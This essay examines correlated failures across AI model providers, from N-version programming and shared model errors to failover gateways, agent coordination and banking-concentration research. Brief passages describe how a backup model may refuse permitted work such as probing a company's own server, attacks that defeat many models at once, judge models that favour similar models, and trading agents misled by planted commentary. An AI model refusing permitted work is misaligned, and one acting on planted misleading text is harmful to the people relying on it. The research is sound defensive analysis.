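In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides, from a set of radar points, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Programs had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and all 27 then ran on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, as Ron, Baudry and Monperrus recount in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). A few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry, caused most of the shared failures. Although the students had worked separately, they made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the task.

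Eckhardt and Lee had explained in 1985 why this should happen. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input *x*. It is high for hard inputs and close to zero for easy ones, and its average over all inputs is *p*, the failure rate of a single version. Because the programmers work separately, the chance that two versions both fail on a particular input is θ(*x*) × θ(*x*). Averaging this over all inputs gives the average of a square, which equals the square of the average plus the variance:

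chance that both fail = average of θ(*x*)² = *p*² + variance of θ

If two separately written programs each failed with probability *p*, and their failures were independent, both would fail on the same input with probability *p*². The actual probability is *p*² plus the variance in failure probability across inputs. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice separately written programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

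Suppose 10% of the wholesaler's invoices are smudged scans. Any one program misreads a tenth of those and never misreads a clean invoice, so *p* is 1%. Two programs both fail on

0.10 × 0.10² = 0.001

or 0.1% of invoices, which is ten times the 0.01% that independence predicts. In a million invoices, one program misreads 10,000, and both misread 1,000 instead of 100. Yet the correlation ρ between their failures is only about 0.09. When failures are rare, even a weak correlation uses up much of the benefit of a second version, although the second version still removes nine errors in ten.

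The formula assumes that the same inputs are hard for both programs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a more general version in which different inputs can be hard for each. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures whether inputs that are hard for one program also tend to be hard for the other. If the second program had trouble with foreign currencies instead of smudged scans, the two would fail together much less often. The covariance can even be negative, in which case the programs fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller showed that deliberately using different methods could in principle achieve this. Whether rival AI companies work separately therefore matters less than whether the same tasks are hard for their models.

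### Programs written by models

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. They gave the original specification to five systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, which ran 23 models between them, and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Over a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they had failed independently.

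Majority voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and majority votes among three programs failed 131 times. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without it, that average is about 173, which makes the benefit of voting look much smaller.

Voting among three programs protects well against one bad program, because the other two outvote it, but much less against a mistake that many programs share. In this experiment, many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, probably because at least two of their programs made this mistake. The 11 Codex programs that passed the tests had no failures, so choosing the right agent would have done at least as well as any vote.

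*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems. Average reliability, the share of cases in which the result passed every test, was 88% for a single program and 91% for a majority vote of five. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have reached about 95%, so the actual gain was only 44% of the gain expected with independent failures.

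When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved 24% of the promised gain. Mixing models nearly doubled the benefit of voting, but most of the shared failures remained. The choice of models also mattered a great deal. The least similar pair, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of the promised gain. But no combination beat the best model alone. GPT-OSS reached 98% by itself, while the most reliable pair reached 97%.

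Failures can also look more varied than they are. For one problem, Nogueira and colleagues found 16 different patterns of failed tests among 34 partly correct programs. When they read the code, they found that most of the patterns came from one reasoning error, which showed up differently depending on the details of each program. Failures coincided most on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows, which are often the cases where a company would most want a second opinion.

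### When models agree on the wrong answer

When two models both fail at a task, comparing their answers warns somebody to look if the answers differ, but gives false reassurance if they match. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often pairs of models give the same wrong answer on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests, counting only the questions that both models got wrong.

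On a leaderboard with 71 models, where every question had three wrong options, two models that both answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

Choosing a model from a different company made little difference to how often models agreed on their errors. On the smaller leaderboard, two models from the same company did so about two percentage points more often than two from different companies, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors 13 to 14 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy.

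Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared more than 100 open-weight models using a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. They also found that models from different developers made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. They warn that this makes it risky to rely on one model to oversee another. In their tests, a model acting as a judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen when the judge accepts a wrong answer it would have given itself.

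These results seem to conflict with those of Nogueira and colleagues, whose stronger models had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones, but the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues counted how often models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, whereas Nogueira and colleagues counted how often programs failed the same tests. Strong models could fail together less often but give the same wrong answer more often when they do. Some of the agreement on multiple-choice tests may also come from errors in the answer key, since two models that both give the right answer would then be marked wrong. It is therefore too early to say that rival models are converging at every kind of work.

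Shared errors can make a majority vote of several models less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the majority vote did not always select it. Fifteen models with independent errors, each right only three-quarters of the time, would reach about 98% by majority vote. Among the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option.

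Some measurements exaggerate the problem, though. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcomes are the same for both. Much of the 0.77 may therefore come from events that nobody could have predicted.

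### What rival models have in common

Ghanem lists several things that two AI systems can share, including training data, a common ancestor, training methods and the tools around the model. Switching vendors changes some of these, but many vendors train on much of the same public text. Ghanem also cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models differed only slightly from one another and made broadly the same coding errors.

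Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, prove that shared data can make common failures unavoidable. The simplest case is a rare kind of input that happens to be missing from the training data. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 uses an unusual layout, and a provider trains a model on 1,000 invoices. The chance that none of them has this layout is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Suppose a layout appears on one in 1,000 invoices. If five providers train on the same 1,000 invoices, there is a 37% chance that the layout is missing from the training data of all five. If each provider collects its own 1,000, that chance falls to 0.37⁵, or about 0.7%. Real training sets are vastly larger and overlap only partly, but some inputs are rare enough to be missing from all of them.

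Cohen and colleagues separate this kind of failure from errors that depend on chance during training, such as a model's random starting values. Retraining a model on the same data can help with those errors, but only more data can teach it about a case missing from the original data. A second provider with access to different records might therefore be more useful than one with a different design but the same records.

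### Counting the attacks that a group of models can withstand

An attacker can look for inputs that defeat many models at once, and testing each model separately doesn't show how exposed the whole group is. If all 20 models in a group fail their individual tests, each might have a different weakness, or one attack might defeat them all. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the term "monoculture collapse" for agents that share vulnerabilities because they run on similar models.

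*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much models share weaknesses. Systemic adversarial robustness is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together defeat a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the number of models in the group. Suppose the chosen share is 85% of 20 models, or 17. If a single attack defeats 17 models, the score is 1/20 = 0.05. If every attack works on only one model, an attacker needs 17 attacks, and the score is 17/20 = 0.85. A low score means that the models have the same weaknesses, whether or not each is easy to attack.

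The researchers first tried the measure on small models that recognise handwritten digits. When attack strength was limited, a group of models with different designs and training scored substantially higher than a group that differed only in their random starting values. They then trained 20 varied models on the answers of a single teacher model, a technique known as distillation. After this, an attacker needed substantially fewer distinct attacks. Attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before, so testing one model at a time would have missed the change.

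Developers of language models use distillation too. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that groups of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and from a Claude Opus model had lower estimated scores than their parent models. A company that picks two open-weight models from different developers could therefore end up with two models distilled from the same parent. The estimates don't transfer easily to GPT, Claude and Gemini, because the researchers assume an attacker who can see inside the models. The true scores could also be lower than the estimates, because the method may miss a smaller set of attacks that would do the same damage.

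### Agents that read the same news

Similar behaviour can be useful when it is right. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 scenarios for trading a single asset in a simulated market. They then removed the part of each model's response that followed the gap between the asset's price and its true value. The remaining behaviour was correlated across models, and more strongly so for more capable ones. Sharing a provider made no significant difference to this correlation.

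If the remaining behaviour were independent across models, it would average out as more models joined the market. The researchers estimate that its variance can't fall below 0.010 however many models take part, which is about half the 0.021 for a single model. That implies an average correlation between models of nearly 0.5. But seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model belongs to six of them, so the result rests on less evidence than 21 independent pairs would provide.

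In the market, the true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random, prices followed the true value more closely. The researchers then gave every agent the same eight pieces of commentary, all wrongly claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When only AI agents were trading, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, less often than expected by chance.

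The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured whether they would follow a misleading instruction. Ross and colleagues tested only markets in which all the agents came from one model family. Still, Claude and Gemini agents both made bad trades when they read the same false commentary. A company that switches from one to the other but keeps the same news feed may get the same bad trades.

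### When a better algorithm leaves everyone worse off

Economists and computer scientists have studied shared decisions most closely in hiring. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared algorithm can be each company's best choice and still leave overall welfare lower than separate, less consistent evaluators would.

Two companies each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 1 and 0 to whichever company hires them. The companies are equally likely to choose first. An algorithm ranks the candidates correctly 90% of the time and reverses their order 10% of the time. Each company's own staff reverse the order 20% of the time, independently of the other company's staff. The table shows the average value of one company's hire.

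| | Other company uses the algorithm | Other company uses its own staff |
|---|---|---|
| Company uses the algorithm | 5.00 | 5.77 |
| Company uses its own staff | 4.77 | 5.14 |

Each company does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both use it, each gets 5.00, compared with 5.14 if both rely on their own staff. The shared algorithm is wrong 10% of the time, and then neither company hires the best candidate. When both use their own staff, the best candidate goes unhired only if both make the mistake, which happens 4% of the time. Companies that all pick the most accurate model could similarly lose the chance to correct one another's errors.

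In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) accept that diversity can provide more information, but they doubt several other objections to shared algorithms. The most common is that an applicant the algorithm ranks low will be shut out everywhere. Kim and colleagues found some support for this objection in a simulation where 20 firms each chose a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' rankings were independent.

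Hedden and Raghavan reply that what matters is who gets a job, and that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the algorithm. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people are left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. An applicant who comes second in a shared ranking loses the first job but gets the next. Sharing may also make discrimination easier to find and remove, because there is only one ranking to examine.

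This reply works only where something limits the number of people who can lose. Nothing limits how many agents can misread an invoice, and if they all rely on one faulty model, the total number of errors does rise. The argument about information is therefore more relevant to AI agents than the argument about exclusion.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that even the benefit of information doesn't require several companies. One provider could combine many algorithms into a single service that everybody could use and that performs at least as well as the separate ones, though they are unsure whether this is practical. The vote on Colombian law suggests that simply combining models that share errors may work less well than using the best one alone.

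### Shared suppliers and similar decisions

Two model providers can also fail together because they rent from the same cloud company or send their traffic through the same network. Switching between them doesn't help when the shared supplier is down.

A report by the University of St. Gallen and Zurich Insurance Group examines weaknesses that seemingly independent AI systems share (University of St. Gallen, *AI Resilience*, 2026). It distinguishes concentration risk, which comes from common suppliers, from correlation risk, in which different systems respond or fail alike (Business Quarter, *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience*, 2026). Systems with a high correlation risk may all keep running but make the same bad decision.

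The report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and doesn't measure how often either kind of failure occurs. But its distinction is useful because a company has to investigate the two risks differently. A company can find out whether its suppliers share a cloud by asking where their services run, although they may not tell it everything. Contracts and supplier lists don't show whether two models misread the same invoices, so the company has to give both models a sample of its own work and compare their errors.

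### What a second provider buys

A second provider gives a lot of protection against outages. On 3 September 2026, claude.ai and ChatGPT were down together for between 34 and 93 minutes, depending on how you count ChatGPT's second period of errors. If they had no other overlap in the 90 days to early September, someone who could switch immediately from Claude to ChatGPT would have avoided between 88% and 96% of Claude's 13 hours of downtime. Someone switching the other way would have avoided between 80% and 93% of ChatGPT's eight hours. But 90 days is a short record, and a few hours' outage at a cloud company that both use could change these figures.

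Suppose two models are each wrong on 5% of tasks, and a company accepts an answer only when they agree. The table compares independent models with models that agree at the rate Kim and colleagues found on the smaller leaderboard. The 50% rate at which the second model fails on the first one's errors is an assumption, because the actual rate varies with the models and the work.

| | Independent models | Models with shared weaknesses |
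|---|---|---|
| First model is wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Second model is also wrong on those tasks | 5% | 50% |
| Both give the same answer when both are wrong | 33% | 60% |
| Wrong answers that the company accepts | 0.08% | 1.5% |

The comparison catches about 98% of the first model's errors if the models are independent. It catches 70% if they share weaknesses, or about 57% if they agree on their errors as often as they did on Colombian law. The two models would also disagree on 6% of all tasks, and somebody would have to settle each disagreement. The models in these studies are at least a generation behind those now in use, so a company that relies on this check should measure the rates itself.

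A second provider offers the least protection when both models receive the same false information or have learned the same weakness from one teacher model. It offers much more when something breaks at the first provider, as with Anthropic's routing fault in 2025.

For ordinary errors, a check that doesn't use a model may be more independent than a model from another provider. Ghanem points out that conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs don't share a model's blind spots, at least for the kinds of fault they cover. For example, a short script can confirm that an invoice's items add up to its total, whichever company's model read it.

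## What new failures does a diverse set of providers bring?

A second provider helps in an outage only if the agent's work can move to it. The strongest argument against diversity is that the move itself can cause faults even when every provider's service works perfectly, and no provider is responsible for those faults. A switch from Claude to Gemini can fail where the reverse works, so each direction counts separately. Three models therefore allow six kinds of switch, and nine allow 72.

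### Moving a half-finished task

Suppose the wholesaler's agent has matched an invoice to its delivery record and is about to schedule the payment when its model provider goes down. A gateway sends the next request to another provider.

When an application switches to another provider's model during an outage, the second model has only the information the application sends it. A request usually contains the whole conversation so far, so the application can resend it to the second provider. But some services store the conversation on the provider's own servers, and providers often hide part of a model's reasoning. If the first model had identified two invoices as duplicates and that reasoning stayed on its provider's servers, the second might pay both. It might also repeat a payment that went through just before the outage, unless the payment system rejects a second request with the same reference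 number.

Pandey and Singh (*ContinuityBench*, 2026) tested how well a conversation continues after a switch to another provider's model. They wrote 150 conversations in which the user states a fact, talks about other things and finally asks for the fact. They made OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fail at that last question and sent the request to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over five runs, Claude answered correctly in 744 of 750 cases when it received the whole conversation, and in none when it received only the last question.

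The paper presents the version without the conversation history as standard industry practice. But it also says that two popular gateways, LiteLLM and Portkey, resend the same request, which would normally include the history. The experiment therefore shows that a conversation can move between providers quite easily, but not that ordinary gateways lose its history.

Even with the full history, a model that takes over from another may continue differently than it would have from its own work. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having one model write all but the last answer in a conversation and another write the last. It covered all 72 switches among nine models on two tests, and compared each result with the second model's score when it had written the whole conversation. Of the 144 comparisons,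 34 showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about seven expected by chance. Twenty-five of the 34 were improvements, and the paper suggests that weaker models benefited from continuing in a stronger model's format. The worst switch, from GPT-5 nano to Claude Haiku 4.5, cut the share of conversations that met every instruction by almost eight percentage points.

Switching models partway through does more harm on longer tasks. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) ran coding agents 58,000 times, mostly with a switch between a cheap model and a stronger one during the task. When the stronger model took over with the full record of the earlier work, it closed only 47% of the gap in success rate between the two Claude models, and 36% for the GPT models. With the edited files alone, it closed 64% and 84%. A weaker model taking over from a stronger one lost much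 of the stronger model's advantage if it didn't have the record. A failover system that always forwards the full record may therefore suit a weaker backup better than a stronger one. Both models in each switch came from the same provider, so a company that uses only one provider can still have this problem.

Developers also tune their instructions, or prompts, to a particular model. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts tuned for one model on another in 49 combinations. Accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that accuracy fell by an average of 1.4% on a language-reasoning test. These effects are modest, but neither result comes from agents using tools, and one misplaced field in a tool call can stop a payment.

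Refusals are harder to plan for. A backup model may decline a step that the first model accepted, such as probing the company's own server for weaknesses. The gateway will probably record the refusal as a successful response and therefore not try a third provider.

Permissions can also change if the backup is a different agent product and not just a different model. MCP standardises the messages between applications and tools, but Majeed and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how an application lists its tool servers or whether a person has to approve a tool call. A company that switches products may have to set up its permitted tools again, and could lose an approval step without noticing.

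### The gateway as a new hub

A gateway can handle much of this switching, but it has faults of its own. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) catalogues five, two from its own stress tests and three from public bug reports about LiteLLM. Pandey and Singh both work at Metriqual, which sells gateway software, so they have a commercial interest in the weaknesses of existing gateways. Five entries are also too few to show how common any fault is.

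Two of the five faults are silent, meaning that the gateway reports success while passing on corrupted data:

- A model can request several tools at once, and the gateway passes on each request in numbered pieces. In one bug, the gateway numbered every request zero, so the application joined separate requests into one garbled instruction. The error appeared only on the next turn, which sent developers looking in the wrong place.
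- In the authors' test system, simultaneous conversations overwrote one another's histories. With five conversations at once, nearly all kept their context, but with 100 only about 28% did. The backup model was receiving fragments of other people's conversations.

The retry storm was much easier to notice. After a brief fault at a provider, 100 test agents all retried at the same fixed interval. Their retries kept arriving together and using up the provider's request limit, and 25% of requests failed permanently.

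*ContinuityBench* describes a similar storm at a backup provider. The backup was a free version of Gemini that accepted 15 requests a minute, and 100 conversations retried every two seconds. That makes 3,000 requests a minute competing for 15 places. The usual cure is to wait longer after each failure and add a random delay, known as jitter, so that the agents spread out. Pandey and Singh used

wait = the smaller of 30 seconds and (2ᵃ + a random number from 0 to 1) seconds

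where *a* is the number of earlier retries. Their final run had no dropped connections, but they had also replaced Gemini with Claude as the backup, so the run doesn't show that better timing was enough. Even perfectly spaced, 100 requests at 15 a minute take nearly seven minutes. Jitter prevents a stampede, but it can't supply the spare capacity that a backup provider needs.

The other two faults show how a gateway becomes a hub. In one, the gateway counts requests in progress but doesn't subtract those that end in an error. Once the count reaches the limit, the gateway rejects every new request from that customer, even if none is running. Provider failures trigger this bug, so it occurs when the customer most needs to switch providers. In the other, one slow operation, such as fetching an image from an address that doesn't respond, freezes every other request going through the gateway.

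A gateway that routes requests between providers adds a part that must work for every request. Suppose a company uses OpenAI's API, with its reported availability of 99.94%, and adds Anthropic's, at 99.5%, as an instant backup. If the two fail independently, both are down only 0.0003% of the time. But the backup improves availability only if the gateway is down for less than about 78 minutes in 90 days. If the company starts with Anthropic's API and adds OpenAI's as the backup, that limit rises to almost 11 hours.

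The effect on the whole ecosystem could be worse. If ten equal model providers serve 1,000 agents through one hosted gateway, the HHI for models is 0.10, but a gateway outage stops all 1,000. Companies that each run their own copy of the gateway software avoid that shared outage, though they can still share a flaw, as the LiteLLM compromise showed. An application can also keep a direct connection to one provider for emergencies, but its developers have to maintain and test it.

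### When one partner is careless

Many connected suppliers can also weaken one another's reasons to invest in security. In *Interdependent Security* (2003), Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal give the example of an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't.

Suppose two tool providers work on the same accounts, and each would lose $1 million in a breach. An unprotected provider has a 20% chance of a direct break-in. Its partner then faces a 10% chance that attackers reach it through that provider. Protection costs $190,000 and stops direct attacks, but not attacks through a partner. Each provider can lose the $1 million only once. The table shows each provider's expected costs, including protection.

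| | B protects itself | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A protects itself | A $190,000, B $190,000 | A $290,000, B $200,000 |
| A doesn't | A $200,000, B $290,000 | A $280,000, B $280,000 |

Protection is worth $200,000 to A if B is also protected, but only $180,000 if B isn't, because attackers may get in through B anyway. If protection costs $190,000, A therefore saves $10,000 by buying it in the first case and $10,000 by going without it in the second. With nine unprotected partners, each adding the same 10% risk, the value of A's protection falls to about $77,000 (200,000 × 0.9⁹).

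In the earlier example of two connected firms, each did better by spending little on protection, whatever the other did. Here, both providers will pay for protection if each is confident that the other will. A contract or a trusted security certificate might give them that confidence, and a single owner of both providers would not need such assurance. Like the weakest-link argument, this argument applies mainly to tool providers with access to the same systems.

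### Teams of identical and mixed agents

Agents that run on different models may also have to work together, for example when the wholesaler's agent arranges a delivery slot with a supplier's agent.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tested whether models can coordinate without agreeing on a code in advance. In one game, the first agent sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off to tell its partner which. A correct guess earns the pair ten points and a wrong one loses them ten. The first agent can instead give up five points to reveal the animal, which guarantees a net gain of five. In one failed attempt, Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Each model treated its own code as the natural one. Overall, the agents scored well below the five points they could have guaranteed by revealing the animal.

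Using the same model on both sides didn't reliably solve the problem. Gemini coordinated with itself because it always chose the same code. But when GPT-5.2 was told that its partner was an identical copy, it relied on a shared code that didn't exist. It revealed the animal in about 5% of games instead of 75%, and turned the light on no matter which animal it saw.

Mixed teams also coordinated worse in a harder test, but most did better on tasks that one agent could do alone. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) put teams of three agents in a simulated survival world, where some tasks needed only one agent and others needed several to act together or in quick succession. It compared six mixed teams with the average score of the same models in single-model teams, where all three agents ran on one model. All six mixed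 teams did worse on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average, which is a lot when a typical single-model team earned only about 7% of the available coordination reward. Five of the six did better on the other tasks, and the average gain across all six was 1.1 points. Most of the mixed teams played only ten games each. Changing which model had which role raised one mixed team's coordination score from 5.0% to 8.6%, still below the 11.9% average for its members' single-model teams.

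*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) tested whether groups of agents could choose numbers that add up to a hidden target without communicating. After each round, the agents learned how far off their total was. Groups of two or three agents from different models took an average of 13.8 of the 15 possible rounds, compared with 5.0 to 11.3 for single-model groups. Larger mixed groups never reached the target. When the feedback was only "too high" or "too low", small mixed groups took 8.4 rounds, which was within the range for single-model groups. The models were fairly old, and many single-model groups also struggled because the agents kept overcorrecting.

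Conversation can help, but it doesn't remove the differences. In Davidson, Fourney and colleagues' *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), two agents each saw half of a maze and had to agree on a route. The odds of a disagreement were 40% lower when both agents were copies of the same model. Some mixed pairs still did well, and Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get better results with Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-4.1 than either of those models did with its own copy. Results also depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 out of 1 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, partly because o3 copied its partner's vaguer way of describing the maze.

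Other evidence is more favorable to mixed groups. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) found that mixed teams scored between teams made up only of the weaker model and teams made up only of the stronger one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a 2025 benchmark in which language-model agents performed no worse with unfamiliar partners. Teams of identical agents seem to have the advantage when agents must synchronize their actions, but not in every kind of shared work.

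*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that two copies of a model tend to do well when they need to make the same choice and badly when they need to make different ones. If a hundred delivery agents run on one model, they may all try to book the same loading bay at eight o'clock. Provider concentration would make this problem worse, but a booking system would solve it whether or not the agents share a model.

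### What standards and practice can cure

A common standard removes the extra work that arbitrary differences create. If every provider numbered tool requests in the same way, gateways wouldn't have to translate them. A standard could also specify what agents should do when they have no shared code. Hayler and colleagues instructed their agents, in a short set of written principles, to avoid any signal that would work just as well with its meanings reversed. The agents then consistently paid to reveal the animal. The principles reduced GPT-5.2's failure rate in five of nine games, but in some games they made agents too cautious to develop a useful code as they played.

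Davidson and colleagues argue that nobody can define a protocol in advance for every situation, or force one on agents that different parties control. Two models that follow the same protocol may still judge a doubtful invoice differently or refuse different requests.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared component too, so even applications that avoid its official libraries would share a flaw in the protocol itself. Several independent implementations protect against coding mistakes only if the standard they follow is sound.

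Defenders of diversity can reply that many of these failures are ordinary engineering faults in new software. LiteLLM's developers have already fixed the misnumbered tool requests. Programmers solved retry storms, stuck counters and overwritten records long ago in other systems, and gateway developers can use the same methods. Some of these faults can also occur with only one provider. A hundred agents can overwhelm it with retries, and Anthropic's customers had to switch models when it withdrew Fable 5.

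These fixes depend on regular use. If a company uses its backup provider only during an outage, a changed format or an expired key can go unnoticed for months. Sending the backup a small share of everyday work would expose such faults while the main provider is still available.

Differences in judgement between models also make a second model useful. A model that interprets an ambiguous instruction differently may disrupt a handover, but it may also catch the first model's mistake. Training competing providers' models to agree on everything would make switching between them easier, but it would also make them less able to check one another.

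Testing also has to be repeated, because each new version of a model can change how it works with all the others. With three models, an update to one affects four of the six possible switches, and with nine it affects 16 of the 72. Khraishi and colleagues found that two numbers for each model, one for how it influences the model that takes over from it and one for how it responds to another model's work, explained about 70% of the variation in their results. A company could reduce this work by using those numbers to choose which switches to test first.

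## What do financial regulators and insurers make of concentrated suppliers?

Economists have argued for decades about whether a country is safer with a few large banks or many small ones. A large bank can spread its loans over more regions and industries, its profits give its owners more to lose, and supervisors have fewer banks to watch. But a government is less likely to let a very large bank fail, which may tempt the bank to take bigger risks, and its failure does more damage.

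### A few large banks or many small ones

Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine examined how bank concentration relates to systemic banking crises in *Bank Concentration, Competition, and Crises* (2006), using data on 69 countries from 1980 to 1997. They measured concentration as the share of a country's bank assets held by its three largest banks. Crises were less likely in countries with more concentrated banking, after allowing for economic growth, inflation, bank regulation and the quality of national institutions.

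They also found fewer crises in countries with fewer restrictions on new banks and on what banks could do. The two results are compatible because concentration and competition are different things. For example, three big banks that could lose business to new rivals may compete harder than 30 small banks that the law protects from them.

John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò reached a different conclusion in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005), which presents a model rather than data. In earlier theories, the bank decides how risky its loans are, and competition erodes its profits until it has little to lose by taking risks. In Boyd and De Nicolò's model, borrowers decide how risky their projects are, and they choose riskier ones when a bank with few rivals charges them more interest.

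Suppose a borrower needs $1,000 and can choose between two projects. The safer one has a 98% chance of paying $1,300, and the riskier one has a 92% chance of paying $1,315. If the project fails, the borrower repays nothing.

| Interest rate | Borrower's average profit, safer project | Borrower's average profit, riskier project | Bank's average repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $245.00 | $243.80 | $1,029 |
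| 15% | $147.00 | $151.80 | $1,058 |

The borrower picks the safer project at an interest rate of 5% and the riskier one at 15%. A bank with strong rivals may have to charge 5%. Without them it will charge 15%, because it collects more on average even though the chance of default rises from 2% to 8%. Boyd, De Nicolò and Abu Al Jalal later examined about 2,500 American banks and a larger group in 134 other countries, and found that banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail.

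The two camps disagree partly because Beck and colleagues counted crises that hit a whole banking system, while Boyd and colleagues estimated the risk to each bank. In the banking example from Beale et al., each bank became safer while joint failures became more common, and the reverse can also happen. Systemic crises are also rare, so country-level results depend on a few dozen events and on how researchers date them.

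Later research hasn't settled the matter. Klaus Schaeck, Martin Čihák and Simon Wolfe (2009) measured competition directly in 45 countries, by how closely banks' revenues followed their costs. More competitive systems had fewer crises, as Beck and colleagues would expect, but more concentrated systems had more crises. David Martínez-Miera and Rafael Repullo (2010) pointed out that when banks charge lower interest rates, fewer borrowers default, but the banks also earn less from good loans to cover the bad ones. In their model, adding banks to a concentrated market can make bank failures rarer at first and then more common.

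Some of these arguments apply to AI providers better than others. A profitable provider has more to lose from a scandal, and a regulator could watch three companies more closely than 300. The argument about interest rates has no obvious equivalent for AI. The banking research shows that a concentration index by itself is a poor guide to stability, even with decades of data from dozens of countries. The record for AI agents covers only a few years and a handful of providers.

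### Hubs that regulators created on purpose

After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 governments decided they wanted more concentration in one part of finance. They agreed that standardised derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something like an interest rate, should go through clearing houses. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade, so each side has a contract with the clearing house instead of the other side.

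A clearing house reduces what its members owe by cancelling debts that offset each other. Suppose bank A owes B $100 million, B owes C $100 million, and C owes A $80 million. If the three settle separately, $280 million is at risk. If all three deal with one clearing house, A owes it $20 million, it owes C $20 million, and B owes nothing. Several clearing houses would cancel fewer debts, so the benefit comes from concentration. Sharing a model provider doesn't bring this benefit, because its customers don't owe one another anything that the provider could cancel.

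A clearing house also has several layers of protection against a member's failure. It first uses the failed member's collateral, then that member's contribution to a shared default fund, then some of its own capital, and then the other members' contributions to the fund. EU rules require it to have enough resources to survive the failure of the two members that would cost it most, in extreme but plausible market conditions.

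These layers were used in September 2018, when a Norwegian trader's bets on electricity prices lost about €114 million more than the collateral behind them. Nasdaq's Stockholm clearing house survived. It paid €7 million of the shortfall from its own capital, and the remaining €107 million came from the default fund of its other members, who had nothing to do with the bets.

Regulators also supervise how clearing houses manage their risks. In November 2026 the Bank of England set out how it would assess clearing houses' applications to outsource risk management (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England sets out new approval rules for UK clearing houses*).

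AI providers have few equivalents:

| Safeguard at a clearing house | Nearest equivalent at a model provider |
|---|---|
| Collateral from every member | None, though limits on requests cap the load one customer can add |
| Its own capital at stake | No financial rule sets a minimum, and contracts usually limit compensation |
| Default fund shared by members | None |
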